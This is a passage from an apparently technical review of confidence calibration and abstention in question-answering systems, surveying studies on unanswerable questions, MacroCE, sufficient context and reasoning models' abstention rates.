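A single temperature can change how questions rank by confidence, even though it keeps the order of the spans within each question. Suppose one question has a single rival span that scores 0.6 below the best, and another has ten rivals that each score 3 below the best. At first, the best spans have probabilities of 0.65 and 0.67. At a temperature of 2, these fall to 0.57 and 0.31, so the first question now has the higher confidence. Using separate temperatures for the retriever and reader can also change the ranking.

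### Why a low calibration error can mislead

*Re-Examining Calibration* (Si, Min and colleagues, 2022) tested the same kind of reader and included a deliberately useless method that gave every answer the same confidence, equal to the reader's accuracy on the development set. On Natural Questions, this method had a calibration error of 2.0%, the lowest in the comparison, while temperature scaling had 4.7% and the unscaled reader had 30.4%.

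Temperature scaling can come close to this useless method. When Si and colleagues used a reader trained on Natural Questions to answer HotpotQA questions, 24.5% of its answers were right. After scaling, every confidence was between 0.1 and 0.5, with right and wrong answers mixed in the same bins. Average confidence was closer to the reader's actual accuracy, but the scores would have done little to help a user tell which answers to trust.

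They proposed a different measure, MacroCE, which has no bins. It averages how far the confidence of right answers falls below 1, averages how far the confidence of wrong answers rises above 0, and gives the two averages equal weight:

$$\text{MacroCE} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{\text{right}}(1 - c_i) + \frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{\text{wrong}} c_i\right] ,$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence of answer $i$, and $n_r$ and $n_w$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. For the town website, the averages are 0.18 and 0.49, so MacroCE is 0.33. Giving every answer the same confidence always produces 0.5, whatever that confidence is.

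By this measure, temperature scaling lowered the error on Natural Questions only from 44.5% to 42.5%. Si and colleagues' method, ConsCal, lowered it to 31.7%. ConsCal saves five copies of the reader during training and gives an answer a confidence of 1 if enough of them agree with the final copy, and 0 otherwise. For a question about who sang a song in *Pulp Fiction*, the reader first predicted the correct band, Urge Overkill, and later switched to the original singer, Neil Diamond. Its final confidence in Diamond was 0.93, or 0.58 after temperature scaling, but ConsCal gave that answer a confidence of 0.

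Twenty people then judged whether the reader's answers to 100 questions were right. Their F1 score was 0.48 when they saw the unscaled confidence, 0.54 with temperature scaling and 0.58 with ConsCal. Si and colleagues take this as support for MacroCE, since temperature scaling would have ranked first by ECE. But temperature scaling also helped people noticeably, which would have been hard to predict from MacroCE.

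MacroCE is also flawed because it rewards extreme confidence even when the evidence is uncertain. On Natural Questions, 35% of the reader's answers were right. ConsCal gave a confidence of 1 to 74% of the right answers and 37% of the wrong ones, so only about 52% of the answers with a confidence of 1 were right. ConsCal is a useful filter, but its confidence can't be compared with a cost-based threshold of 80%. For that, a developer still needs calibrated probabilities, along with a risk-coverage curve to check that they separate right answers from wrong ones.

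### Does confidence detect missing answers?

Kamath and colleagues' main tests contained only questions with answers. To compare selective prediction with recognizing unanswerable questions, they ran two further experiments.

In one experiment, they trained the reader on SQuAD 2.0 and repeated the test on mixed datasets. With the calibrator, the area was 18.38, compared with 18.47 for the reader trained on the original SQuAD. With the reader's own probability, the area was slightly worse, at 20.81 compared with 20.54. Learning to recognize unanswerable questions hardly helped the system avoid wrong answers to answerable ones.

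In the other, they treated any SQuAD 2.0 question as unanswerable if its confidence was below a threshold, and chose the threshold that gave the best score. The calibrator's confidence scored 54.0% exact match and the reader's own probability scored 53.1%, while always abstaining would have scored 48.9%.

These results are good evidence that a score trained for one task doesn't automatically work for the other. They don't rule out a single score that does both, because the calibrator was trained without unanswerable questions and its seven inputs didn't include a no-answer score. The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 were also written to look answerable, so confidence might work better on ordinary retrieval misses.

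Zhang and colleagues tested part of this in 2021 by training calibrators on SQuAD 2.0 itself. A calibrator using Kamath and colleagues' features correctly predicted whether the reader was right 57.6% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues' best version reached 62.6%. Neither figure is impressive, because the reader had never learned to abstain and so got every unanswerable question wrong, about half of the total. If it also missed a fifth of the answerable ones, always predicting "wrong" would be correct about 60% of the time.

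Dhuliawala and colleagues tested their calibration methods on the real unanswerable queries that Asai and Choi had collected, and all of the methods improved the risk-coverage curve. For the query "what harry potter movie came out in 2008", the system returned a phrase about a 2009 film with a confidence of 0.78. Temperature scaling lowered the confidence to 0.53, and a calibrator made of decision trees lowered it to 0.31.

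Lowering confidence in wrong answers is only useful if confidence in right answers falls less. With a reader that writes its answers, the decision-tree calibrator lowered confidence by 46% on wrong answers but also by 38% on right ones. If a wrong answer started at 0.6 and a right one at 0.8, they would fall to about 0.32 and 0.50. Most of the drop is therefore common to both, and a lower threshold for answering would cancel it out.

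A score trained directly on answerability has the opposite weakness. Lee, Han and colleagues (2023), in *When to Read Documents or QA History*, trained a language model to judge whether the retrieved documents could answer a question. On Natural Questions, using this score as the confidence instead of the probability of the answer's words cut the calibration error from 0.305 to 0.154. But the area under the risk-coverage curve rose from 0.290 to 0.307, so the score was slightly worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Averaging both scores with a third, which estimated how consistently the model would give the correct answer, lowered the area to 0.240.

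This makes sense because a passage can contain an answer that the reader fails to find. Wagner measured the difference on questions asked of language models without passages. The table gives the average scores for one model, Gemma 2 2B, in standardized units.

| Question | Confidence in the answer | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
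| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence separates right answers from everything else, but it is similar for wrong answers and unanswerable questions. The answerability score, read from the model's internal states, separates unanswerable questions from the rest but hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The wording of the questions made answerability easier to detect here, since a classifier given only their words reached an AUROC of 0.87. There is still good reason to use both scores when a system must avoid both wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions. On an eight-billion-parameter model, Wagner set limits on both errors and found that separate thresholds for the two scores kept 75% of the right answers, against 31% with a single confidence threshold.

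### Moving a calibrator to new questions

Developers often fit a calibrator on one set of questions and then use it on another. Si and colleagues showed that this can fail badly by resampling a reader's answers to change the share that were right. A temperature fitted when 90% of the answers were right gave a calibration error of 7.2% on that data. The same temperature gave an error of 80.5% when only 10% were right.

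Terven and colleagues tested a less extreme change in October 2026, with the system described earlier in which Qwen3-14B answers trivia questions without passages. The model judges each answer by comparing its logits for the words "True" and "False". If $z$ is the difference between them, the calibrated probability is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha z + \beta)}} .$$

They fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on TriviaQA for both the original model and the trained judge, then used those values on Natural Questions. With a threshold of 0.65, fewer than 35% of the returned answers should be wrong.

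| Measure | Original model, TriviaQA | Trained judge, TriviaQA | Original model, Natural Questions | Trained judge, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.779 | 0.852 | 0.648 | 0.787 |
| Coverage at 0.65 | 40% | 41% | 21% | 15% |
| Wrong answers among those given | 23.0% | 16.2% | 63.2% | 45.7% |

Both versions stayed within the limit on TriviaQA and exceeded it on Natural Questions. The trained judge ranked answers to Natural Questions slightly better than the original model had ranked answers to TriviaQA, but the share of its returned answers that were wrong was almost twice as high. The old probabilities were therefore unreliable on the new questions, even though the ranking was good.

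The automatic grading overstated some of these errors because it required an exact match with a listed answer. Terven and colleagues reviewed 75 responses to Natural Questions and found 19 right answers marked wrong. Correcting the grades raised the judge's average score across both thresholds from −0.012 to −0.004, which is still slightly below the score of zero for always abstaining.

Labeling a few hundred of the new questions and refitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would probably correct much of the overconfidence. It would not restore the lost ranking, because the formula keeps the answers in the same order whenever $\alpha$ is positive. A system with worse ranking will usually have to abstain more often to stay within the same limit on wrong answers.

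## When do readers answer from text that holds no answer?

Readers abstain much less reliably on real queries than their scores on SQuAD 2.0 suggest. Asai and Choi compared SQuAD 2.0 with Natural Questions and TyDi QA, whose questions came from people who didn't know the answers. About half of the training questions in Natural Questions and 60% of those in TyDi QA have no answer on the Wikipedia page paired with them.

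Asai and Choi first measured how much having to decide whether to answer lowers a reader's F1 score. They used ETC, a reader built for long documents, and told it whether each page contained a short answer, only a long answer (usually a paragraph) or no answer. For short answers, they also tried giving it the correct paragraph. The table shows the F1 scores on Natural Questions.

| System | Long answers | Short answers |
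|---|---|---|
| ETC alone | 75.8 | 57.4 |
| ETC, told the answer type | 84.6 | 62.5 |
| ETC, given the paragraph | Not applicable | 62.4 |
| ETC, given both | Not applicable | 68.3 |
| One human annotator | 73.4 | 57.5 |
| Twenty annotators combined | 87.2 | 75.7 |

The human scores come from Kwiatkowski and colleagues. To combine the responses of 20 annotators, they returned the most popular answer if at least eight annotators had marked an answer, and abstained otherwise. They treat the result as a practical upper limit.

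For long answers, errors in deciding whether to answer lowered ETC's score by 8.8 points. When ETC was given the answer type, it scored only 2.6 points below the upper limit, so finding the right paragraph was the smaller problem. For short answers, the two problems lowered the score by about the same amount. Multilingual BERT showed a similar pattern on TyDi QA, where giving it the answer type raised its long-answer F1 from 65.2 to 78.5, close to the human score of 79.9.

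ETC had evidently been abstaining on many answerable questions that it would have got wrong. When it had to answer every question that had a short answer, its recall rose from 49.9% to 62.5%, but its precision fell from 67.5% to 62.5%.

### What the question gives away

Asai and Choi then tested how well different systems could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. One was a BERT classifier that saw only the question. The full readers were ETC for Natural Questions, multilingual BERT for TyDi QA and Retro-Reader for SQuAD 2.0.

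| Source of the prediction | Natural Questions | TyDi QA | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common label | 58.9% | 58.2% | 50.0% |
| Question only | 72.7% | 70.2% | 63.0% |
| Full reader | 82.5% | 79.4% | 94.1% |

Reading the passage added 31 points to the question-only score on SQuAD 2.0, but only 10 on Natural Questions. ETC's direct prediction of the answer type did no better than the question-only classifier. Asai and Choi conclude that most of ETC's ability to abstain came from the thresholds that the scoring script chose afterwards.

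The annotation process explains part of the high question-only score. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' annotators judged whether a question was good before they saw the page. If they thought it ambiguous, incomprehensible or based on a clearly false premise, they never looked for an answer. The "no answer" label for such a question depends only on its wording, so a classifier can learn to predict it without the page.

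Asai and Choi examined 50 questions that both ETC and the question-only classifier got right. About a third were vague or not really questions, such as "history of 1st world war in Bangla language". Others asked for lists or rankings, such as "top 10 air defense systems in the world". Annotators often marked these unanswerable because no single paragraph contained the answer.

Rejecting an incomprehensible query is sensible whatever the passage contains. But a reader that learns to reject "top 10" questions will probably also reject them when the retriever finds a page with the right list. A high question-only score means that a reader can do fairly well on the dataset without learning to check the text.

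One way to remove these clues is to use every question twice, with a passage that answers it and a similar one that doesn't. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues built such pairs from MuSiQue in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026). A classifier that used only word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.48 on them, no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues had a similar safeguard, because they used the same questions with real and blank passages.

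The passage can also reveal that a question is labeled unanswerable. In an evaluation for SemEval-2026, a set of shared language-processing tasks, all 97 unanswerable questions came with an empty passage. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) points out that a system could get a perfect score on them by returning "I don't know" whenever the passage was blank, a rule that would not help with a retriever that always returns text.

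### Why real queries are harder

In SQuAD 2.0, the reader only has to find a mismatch between the question and one short paragraph. A page in Natural Questions has 131 paragraphs on average, and several may partly answer the question. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had argued that questions written to be unanswerable take little reasoning to identify. Retro-Reader's 94.1% supports this claim, although its test also differed from ETC's in text length and in the reader used.

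More recent sets of real questions give mixed results. *PeerQA* (2025) takes its questions from peer reviews of scientific papers. An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model given each paper's full text recognized 56% of the answerable questions and 57% of the unanswerable ones, barely better than chance. In *TyDi QA-WANA* (2025), which covers languages of West Asia and North Africa, both baseline models scored higher on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones in every language except Farsi. However, answerable questions are harder to score well on, because the model must produce the right words as well as not abstain.

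### Six kinds of unanswerable question

Asai and Choi examined 450 questions from Natural Questions by hand to find out why real questions have no answer. They chose only questions for which all annotators agreed that the page held no answer. The error rates in the table show how often each system wrongly predicted that the page held an answer.

| Kind of question | Example | Share of sample | ETC's error rate | Question-only error rate |
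|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, but the page lacks the answer | when is this is us season 2 released on dvd | 25% | 24.1% | 33.9% |
| Needs a longer explanation | what is the difference between a bernese mountain dog and a swiss mountain dog | 20% | 22.9% | 16.9% |
| Needs several pieces of evidence | how many states in india have at least one international border | 6% | 18.5% | 27.5% |
| Ill-formed or too ambiguous | where is turkey commodity largely produced in our country | 38% | 7.2% | 8.5% |
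| False premise | what harry potter movie came out in 2008 | 3% | 14.3% | 42.8% |
| Answerable, but annotators missed the answer | who played will smith's girlfriend in independence day | 8% | 48.6% | 47.2% |

Ill-formed questions were the largest group and the easiest to reject. Apart from the mislabeled questions, ETC did worst on factual questions paired with the wrong page, which produced about a third of its errors. For "who sang the song angel of my life", the page described a different song, "My Life" by Billy Joel, and ETC returned "Billy Joel" with high confidence. The page shared several words with the question and named a singer.

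Reading the page seems to have helped with false premises, where errors fell from six to two, but there were only 14 such questions. On questions that needed an explanation, ETC did worse than the classifier that saw no page. This is plausible because a page about Bernese mountain dogs contains plenty of relevant text, even if no paragraph compares the two breeds.

The mix of problems depends on where the questions come from. Asai and Choi also had native speakers examine 350 questions from TyDi QA in Bengali, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Telugu. Factual questions paired with the wrong page made up between 50% and 74% of each sample, while ill-formed questions made up at most 14%. A reader that scores well by rejecting ill-formed questions would have fewer of them to reject on TyDi QA.

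When Asai and Choi searched for the missing facts for Natural Questions, they found 22% on another Wikipedia page and 76% only on websites outside Wikipedia. For the Japanese questions, 67% were on another Wikipedia page. Searching Wikipedia again would therefore help with most of the missing Japanese answers but few of the English ones.

### Are the unsupported answers really wrong?

ETC answered almost half of the questions whose answers the annotators had missed. These responses were marked wrong, but some were correct. Many other answers counted as unsupported may likewise be correct answers that annotators missed.

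Based on the error rates in the table, ETC wrongly predicted an answer for roughly 83 of the 442 questions in the error analysis. About a fifth of these errors (17) were on mislabeled questions. Another 30% were on questions that needed a longer explanation or several pieces of evidence, where the page might have supported a partial answer. The remaining half were on questions with a missing fact, a false premise or no clear meaning, and labeling errors can't explain those.

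This sample leaves out the questions on which annotators disagreed. Across Natural Questions, two annotators agreed 78.9% of the time on whether a question was answerable, and one annotator agreed with the majority 85.6% of the time. The second figure is slightly inflated because each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority. ETC's accuracy of 82.5% is between the two, so it may have had little room to improve on these labels. On TyDi QA, the corresponding figures were 86.9% and 94.0%, well above multilingual BERT's 79.4%, so disagreement among annotators is a much weaker explanation for the model's errors there.

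Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that much of the disagreement was reasonable. Four experts reviewed 139 long answers and judged 59% clearly correct, 31% correct but debatable and 10% wrong. In one case, 25 people looked for a short answer to "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle". Fourteen chose some version of "to the lungs", six chose a more precise phrase about the arteries, and five decided no short answer was adequate.

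On debatable questions, the final label is partly luck. Suppose that 30% of all possible annotators would mark an answer. The chance that at least two of five do so, which is enough for the question to count as answerable, is

$$1 - 0.7^5 - 5 \times 0.3 \times 0.7^4 = 0.47 .$$

No reader could predict that label much better than a coin toss, however well it understood the page.

Later checks also found many bad labels. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* reports a review of 100 errors by an answerability classifier, half from SQuAD 2.0 and half from a version of Natural Questions. The label was wrong in 26 cases. Among questions labeled unanswerable, it was wrong for 3 of 25 from SQuAD 2.0 and 11 of 25 from Natural Questions. The unanswerable examples from Natural Questions paired each question with another, similar paragraph from the same page, so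 some of those paragraphs likely contained an answer.

A label can also be wrong because the question is badly written. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports problems with up to 30% of the examples in three reading datasets, including SQuAD 2.0. In one example, a crowdworker changed "is" to "isn't" and produced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

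Labeling errors therefore account for a substantial minority of unsupported answers. A developer should read a sample of a system's unsupported answers before raising the threshold, since some of them may be correct.

### Keeping the answer when the question changes

A more direct test is to change a question so that the passage no longer answers it, and see whether the reader still gives an answer. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) did this in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* with a large BERT reader trained on SQuAD 2.0. Given a passage about a Spanish attack on Fort Caroline and asked what the fort was renamed, the reader correctly answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 98%. When they replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer" in the question, it gave the same answer with a probability of 99%.

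One study searched automatically for questions that a reader answers even though the text holds no answer. It replaced names in the original question with other names of the same type, such as one country with another, and counted a change as a failure only if the reader gave the same answer with a higher probability. In these cases, no threshold on that probability can accept the answer to the original question and reject the answer to the altered one.

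With one replacement and at most 32 names to try, the search succeeded for 34% of the questions that the SQuAD 2.0 reader had originally answered. It succeeded for 70% with a reader trained on the original SQuAD, which has no unanswerable questions, so training on SQuAD 2.0 seems to have roughly halved the success rate. With up to six rounds of replacements and 256 names per round, the search succeeded for 54.7% of questions even with the SQuAD 2.0 reader.

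Welbl and colleagues checked 100 of the successful name changes by hand and found that 84% were valid, meaning that they produced a well-formed question with a different answer or none. Swapping other kinds of words, such as verbs, made the reader fail on up to 95% of questions, but only 51% of those changes were valid. The search could also try thousands of versions of each question to find the worst case, so its success rate is a poor estimate of how often the reader would fail with ordinary users.

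Welbl and colleagues then added altered questions, labeled as unanswerable, to the training data. They trained one version of the reader on questions altered at random and another on questions with changes that the search had found would fool the reader.

| Training | Questions with a successful change | F1, answerable | F1, unanswerable | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 only | 54.7% | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
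| With random changes | 18.9% | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| With changes found by search | 28.3% | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

Training on random changes gave the best protection but lowered the reader's score on answerable questions by almost five points. This drop doesn't show in overall F1 because the reader gained about as much on unanswerable questions. The protection also held for names that the reader had not seen in the altered training questions. With those names, the search succeeded for 20.7% of questions, compared with 51.7% for the ordinary reader.

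The altered questions seem to work by discouraging the reader from picking anything of the right type. In another experiment, Welbl and colleagues trained a smaller BERT reader on paragraphs that each contained only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single number for a "how many" question, and tested it on paragraphs with several. Adding altered questions to the training raised F1 on numerical questions from 48.0 to 58.9. A reader trained on a mixture of both kinds of paragraph scored 80.5, so the altered questions only partly made up for the lack of training paragraphs with several possible answers.

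### From one kind of missing answer to another

The event questions that BERT did badly on in the earlier experiments come from *Do We Know What We Don't Know?* (Sulem, Hay and Roth, 2021). They took short texts describing an event and asked where or when it happened. For some unanswerable questions, the text included a place or time that belonged to something else, as with "Where is the loss?" for "She went to Mexico after she lost her seat in the 1997 election". For others, the text had nothing of the right type, as with "When was the arrest?" for "He was arrested for his crimes".

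BERT-large scored 78.4 F1 on the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, but only 20.8 and 28.5 on these two kinds of event question. The 28.5 is more surprising because the reader usually answered even though it had no date or place to copy.

SQuAD 2.0 may contain too few such simple cases for a reader to learn from. For most of its unanswerable questions, the passage contains a plausible wrong answer. Sulem and colleagues cite the question "What was William Johnson's Sioux name?", where the passage gives his Iroquois name. A reader can learn to detect that kind of mismatch without learning that a text with no date can't answer a "when" question. The event texts were also much shorter than SQuAD's paragraphs, which could have distorted the scores.

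Sulem and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI before training it on SQuAD 2.0. One version used all three MultiNLI labels, and the other learned only to separate contradictions from the other two. The table gives F1 scores.

| Training before SQuAD 2.0 | SQuAD 2.0, all questions | Events, answerable | Events, tempting answer | Events, nothing of the right type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 62.4 | 20.8 | 28.5 |
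| MultiNLI, three labels | 81.9 | 71.7 | 46.4 | 75.6 |
| MultiNLI, contradiction or not | 82.6 | 78.1 | 26.0 | 47.2 |

The three-label version was far better at abstaining on the event questions, probably because it was trained to distinguish missing information from both support and contradiction. But the two-label version scored highest on SQuAD 2.0, so a developer choosing by that score would have picked the reader that gave more unsupported answers about events.

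In current language models, the score and the threshold can transfer differently. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states, to predict whether a question was answerable. SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue both include questions whose passage lacks the answer. Across six models, probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.90. Transfer between different kinds of unanswerable question was less predictable. Probes trained on questions that nobody can answer, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?", had an AUROC of only 0.46 to 0.57 on math problems with missing information.

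That failure doesn't prove that models represent the two kinds differently, because the probes may have learned the style of the dataset of questions nobody can answer. A classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.94 on that dataset. After Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the internal states that word frequencies could predict, transfer to the math problems rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. They consider the question unresolved.

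Thresholds transferred badly to new datasets even when the ranking was useful. For two of the models, Kamiński and colleagues trained a probe on several datasets and applied it, with the same threshold, to a dataset left out of training. About half of each dataset was unanswerable, but the probe rejected 94% to 99% of the math problems and none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions. Within individual datasets, its ranking was still better than chance in seven of eight cases.

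*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* reports better results with a simpler score. The method subtracts a model's average internal state on answerable questions from its average on unanswerable ones, then measures how far a new example lies in that direction. On unfamiliar datasets, the share of unanswerable questions the method caught fell by an average of 7.4 points, compared with 30.2 for a trained classifier. Choosing a new threshold using labeled examples from the new dataset brought the method's F1 within 2.6 points of the F1 for a direction derived from that dataset.

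This won't always be enough. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* that answerability probes varied widely in performance on new datasets. The simpler score reached only 59 to 62 F1 on the false premises in CREPE, even with a new threshold.

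## Do language models that write their answers abstain better?

An extractive reader abstains when its null span scores high enough, but a language model that writes its answer has no null span. It abstains by writing something like "The passages don't give the date", usually because it was prompted to do so when the answer is missing. It can also write words that appear nowhere in the passages, so it can answer using facts it learned in training.

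Such a model has no no-answer score unless a developer adds one. The nearest equivalent is the probability of the text it writes, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(a \mid q, C) = \prod_t P(a_t \mid q, C, a_{<t}) ,$$

where $q$ is the question, $C$ the passages, $a_t$ the token at position $t$ of the answer, and $a_{<t}$ the tokens before it. This probability depends on wording as well as content. Suppose a model gives "4 March 1890" a probability of 0.45 and "March 4, 1890" a probability of 0.40. It is 85% sure of the date, but neither version looks safe on its own. Refusals also have many wordings, so there is no single number to subtract, as there is with [CLS].

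*Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) tested Pythia, an older family of open models, and found that its output probabilities overlapped heavily for answerable and unanswerable questions. The study's system searched Pythia's training data, so the result may not apply to text retrieved from other sources.

Developers can add a score by training the model to use one fixed rejection token, by asking it how confident it is, or by reading its internal states. Reading the internal states seems to work better than prompting. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, a simple score based on a direction in those states and a trained classifier both caught more unanswerable questions than prompting, even when the prompt mentioned abstaining as an option.

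### A right answer can still be unsupported

The passage about building the Forth Bridge doesn't give the opening date, so an extractive reader can't return it. A language model might still write "4 March 1890" because it saw the date in training. That answer is correct but unsupported by the passage. This wouldn't matter to someone settling a pub quiz, but it would matter to an aircraft mechanic who needs a figure from the current manual, since the model may give one from an older edition.

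In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the two questions separately. They call a context sufficient if at least one plausible answer follows from it. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the sentence "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a context that gives a wrong answer can be sufficient too.

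They labeled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with 93% of the labels. Checking whether the context contained the correct answer's words matched 81%. They then used Gemini to label three larger datasets. The table shows how often each model answered correctly with contexts that Gemini judged sufficient and with those it judged insufficient.

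| Model | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89% / 41% | 83% / 50% | 68% / 49% |
| GPT-4o | 89% / 44% | 83% / 61% | 72% / 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% / 33% | 74% / 40% | 67% / 38% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 28% / 7% | 23% / 10% | 64% / 38% |

The three larger models answered between a third and three fifths of the questions correctly when given text that supposedly didn't support an answer. Joren and colleagues think memory explains most of this. Some answers were lucky guesses on yes/no questions, and in others the text supplied one fact and the rest came from the model's memory.

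Labeling errors may also contribute, especially on MuSiQue. Joren and colleagues used only its answerable questions, with the passages the dataset provides for each, yet Gemini labeled 55% of the contexts insufficient. If some of those labels were too strict, some answers that seemed unsupported were supported.

The hand-labeled set avoids this problem, although it is small, with 63 sufficient contexts and 52 insufficient ones.

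| Model | Wrong, sufficient | Abstained, sufficient | Right, insufficient | Wrong, insufficient | Abstained, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14% | 2% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 5% | 23% | 15% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 11% | 10% | 37% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 5% | 8% | 19% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25% | 3% | 10% | 35% | 56% |

Here every model abstained on at least half of the insufficient contexts, but on such contexts in the larger datasets, models generally gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. The models of 2024 could evidently abstain, but how often they did depended heavily on the questions.

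Retrieval also made the models abstain less. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without passages and on 18.6% with them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Much of that drop is desirable, since many of the passages contained the answer. The drop is harmful only when the passages don't contain enough information to answer the question, and in the hand-labeled results the models often answered wrongly in those cases.

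Checking a model's citations doesn't fully settle whether its answer has support. *Attribute or Abstain* (Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych, 2024) examined 50 of GPT-3.5's answers about scientific papers, chosen for having the lowest automatic scores for cited evidence. The citations were insufficient in 46 cases, but many of the answers were correct, with an F1 of 66. The model had often failed to cite every paragraph it needed, so rejecting answers with weak citations would also discard correct ones.

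### Adding a sufficiency signal to confidence

Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would discard all the right answers in the second half of each cell in the first table. Joren and colleagues therefore combined a sufficiency label with the model's own confidence. A 24-billion-parameter model called FLAMe supplied the label, and a logistic regression estimated the chance that the answer was wrong:

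$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1 c + w_2 u)}} ,$$

where $c$ is the confidence, $u$ is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if not, and the weights come from labeled examples. For Gemini and GPT-4o, $c$ was a probability that the model stated alongside its answer. For open models, it came from sampling 20 answers and repeatedly asking the model whether they were correct.

Suppose the weights are 2, −3 and −1, and the system answers only if the chance of error is below 0.3. With a confidence of 0.8, that chance is 0.20 if the context is labelled sufficient and 0.40 if it isn't, so the system answers only in the first case. With a confidence of 1, the chance of error is 0.27 even without sufficient context, so the system still answers.

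When the system answered only its safest questions on HotpotQA, combining the sufficiency label with confidence raised the accuracy of Gemma's answers by more than 10% compared with confidence alone. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same dataset, the gain was over 5% when the system answered about 70% of questions. On MuSiQue, where Gemma got only 18.4% of questions right, the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero.

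This is useful for a system that needs correct answers from any source. It doesn't guard against unsupported answers, because the test counts a correct answer from memory as a success. A system that must answer only from its documents has to separately require that the retrieved text be labeled sufficient, and it will lose some correct answers as a result.

FLAMe also has a weakness on questions that need several facts. It reads the context in chunks of 1,600 tokens, and Joren and colleagues call the context sufficient if any single chunk is sufficient. If the necessary facts fall in different chunks, the method would probably miss that the context as a whole is sufficient.

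Training a model to write "I don't know" was less successful. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions from each of two datasets, after changing the answer to "I don't know" for 400 questions with insufficient context. Abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2% of questions on MuSiQue and from 9.2% to 2.0% on HotpotQA.

The training data probably explains this. About 56% of the HotpotQA contexts were insufficient, or roughly 1,100 of the 2,000, so some 700 examples still trained the model to answer without enough text. Li and colleagues, whose training was more successful, used the refusal for every context without support.

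### Does reasoning training help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer, and developers train them largely on problems with a checkable solution. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that two open reasoning models noticed missing information less often than non-reasoning models. They tested 20 models on a benchmark that combines 20 datasets and includes over 35,000 unanswerable questions.

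The table pairs each reasoning model with the model its developers started from. Accuracy is for answerable questions, and the last column gives the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, averaged over the datasets.

| Model | Reasoning training | Accuracy | Correct abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | Yes | 81% | 46% |
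| Qwen2.5 32B | No | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B | Yes | 80% | 43% |

Correct abstentions fell by 20 and 28 points. The written reasoning often contained expressions of doubt, but the final answer was still definite. Giving s1.1 more reasoning tokens generally raised its accuracy but did not improve abstention, and sometimes made it worse.

Model size made little difference. Versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained correctly 66%, 64% and 68% of the time. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in needless abstentions.

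Most of the benchmark is unrelated to retrieved text, including its questions about the future, matters of opinion and false premises. The most relevant group, "underspecified context", contains SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and QASPER (questions about scientific papers), but also math problems without their numbers and medical questions without the patient's details. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 69% of the unanswerable questions in this group.

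Kirichenko and colleagues measured abstention in Tülu 3, an open model with published checkpoints, at successive stages of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Training on example conversations and human preferences improved abstention for most kinds of question but worsened it when the context lacked key details. They suspect that the training data contained few examples of this kind, which fits the evidence from extractive readers that a model learns to abstain mainly on the kinds of question it was trained on.

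Measuring abstention in written text introduces some error. Kirichenko and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to identify abstentions, among which they counted caveats, requests for clarification and partial answers. Its classifications matched human judgments 88% of the time. Its instructions included the label for whether the tested model should have abstained, which may have influenced the classifications.

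The finding about reasoning also comes from only two models, both fine-tuned versions of existing open models. OpenAI trained its o1 model for reasoning, and o1 abstained correctly 66% of the time, about the same as Llama 3.3 70B, but there was no version of o1 without reasoning training to compare it with. These results don't show how reasoning training affects the strongest models of late 2026.

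### When the passage is partly informative

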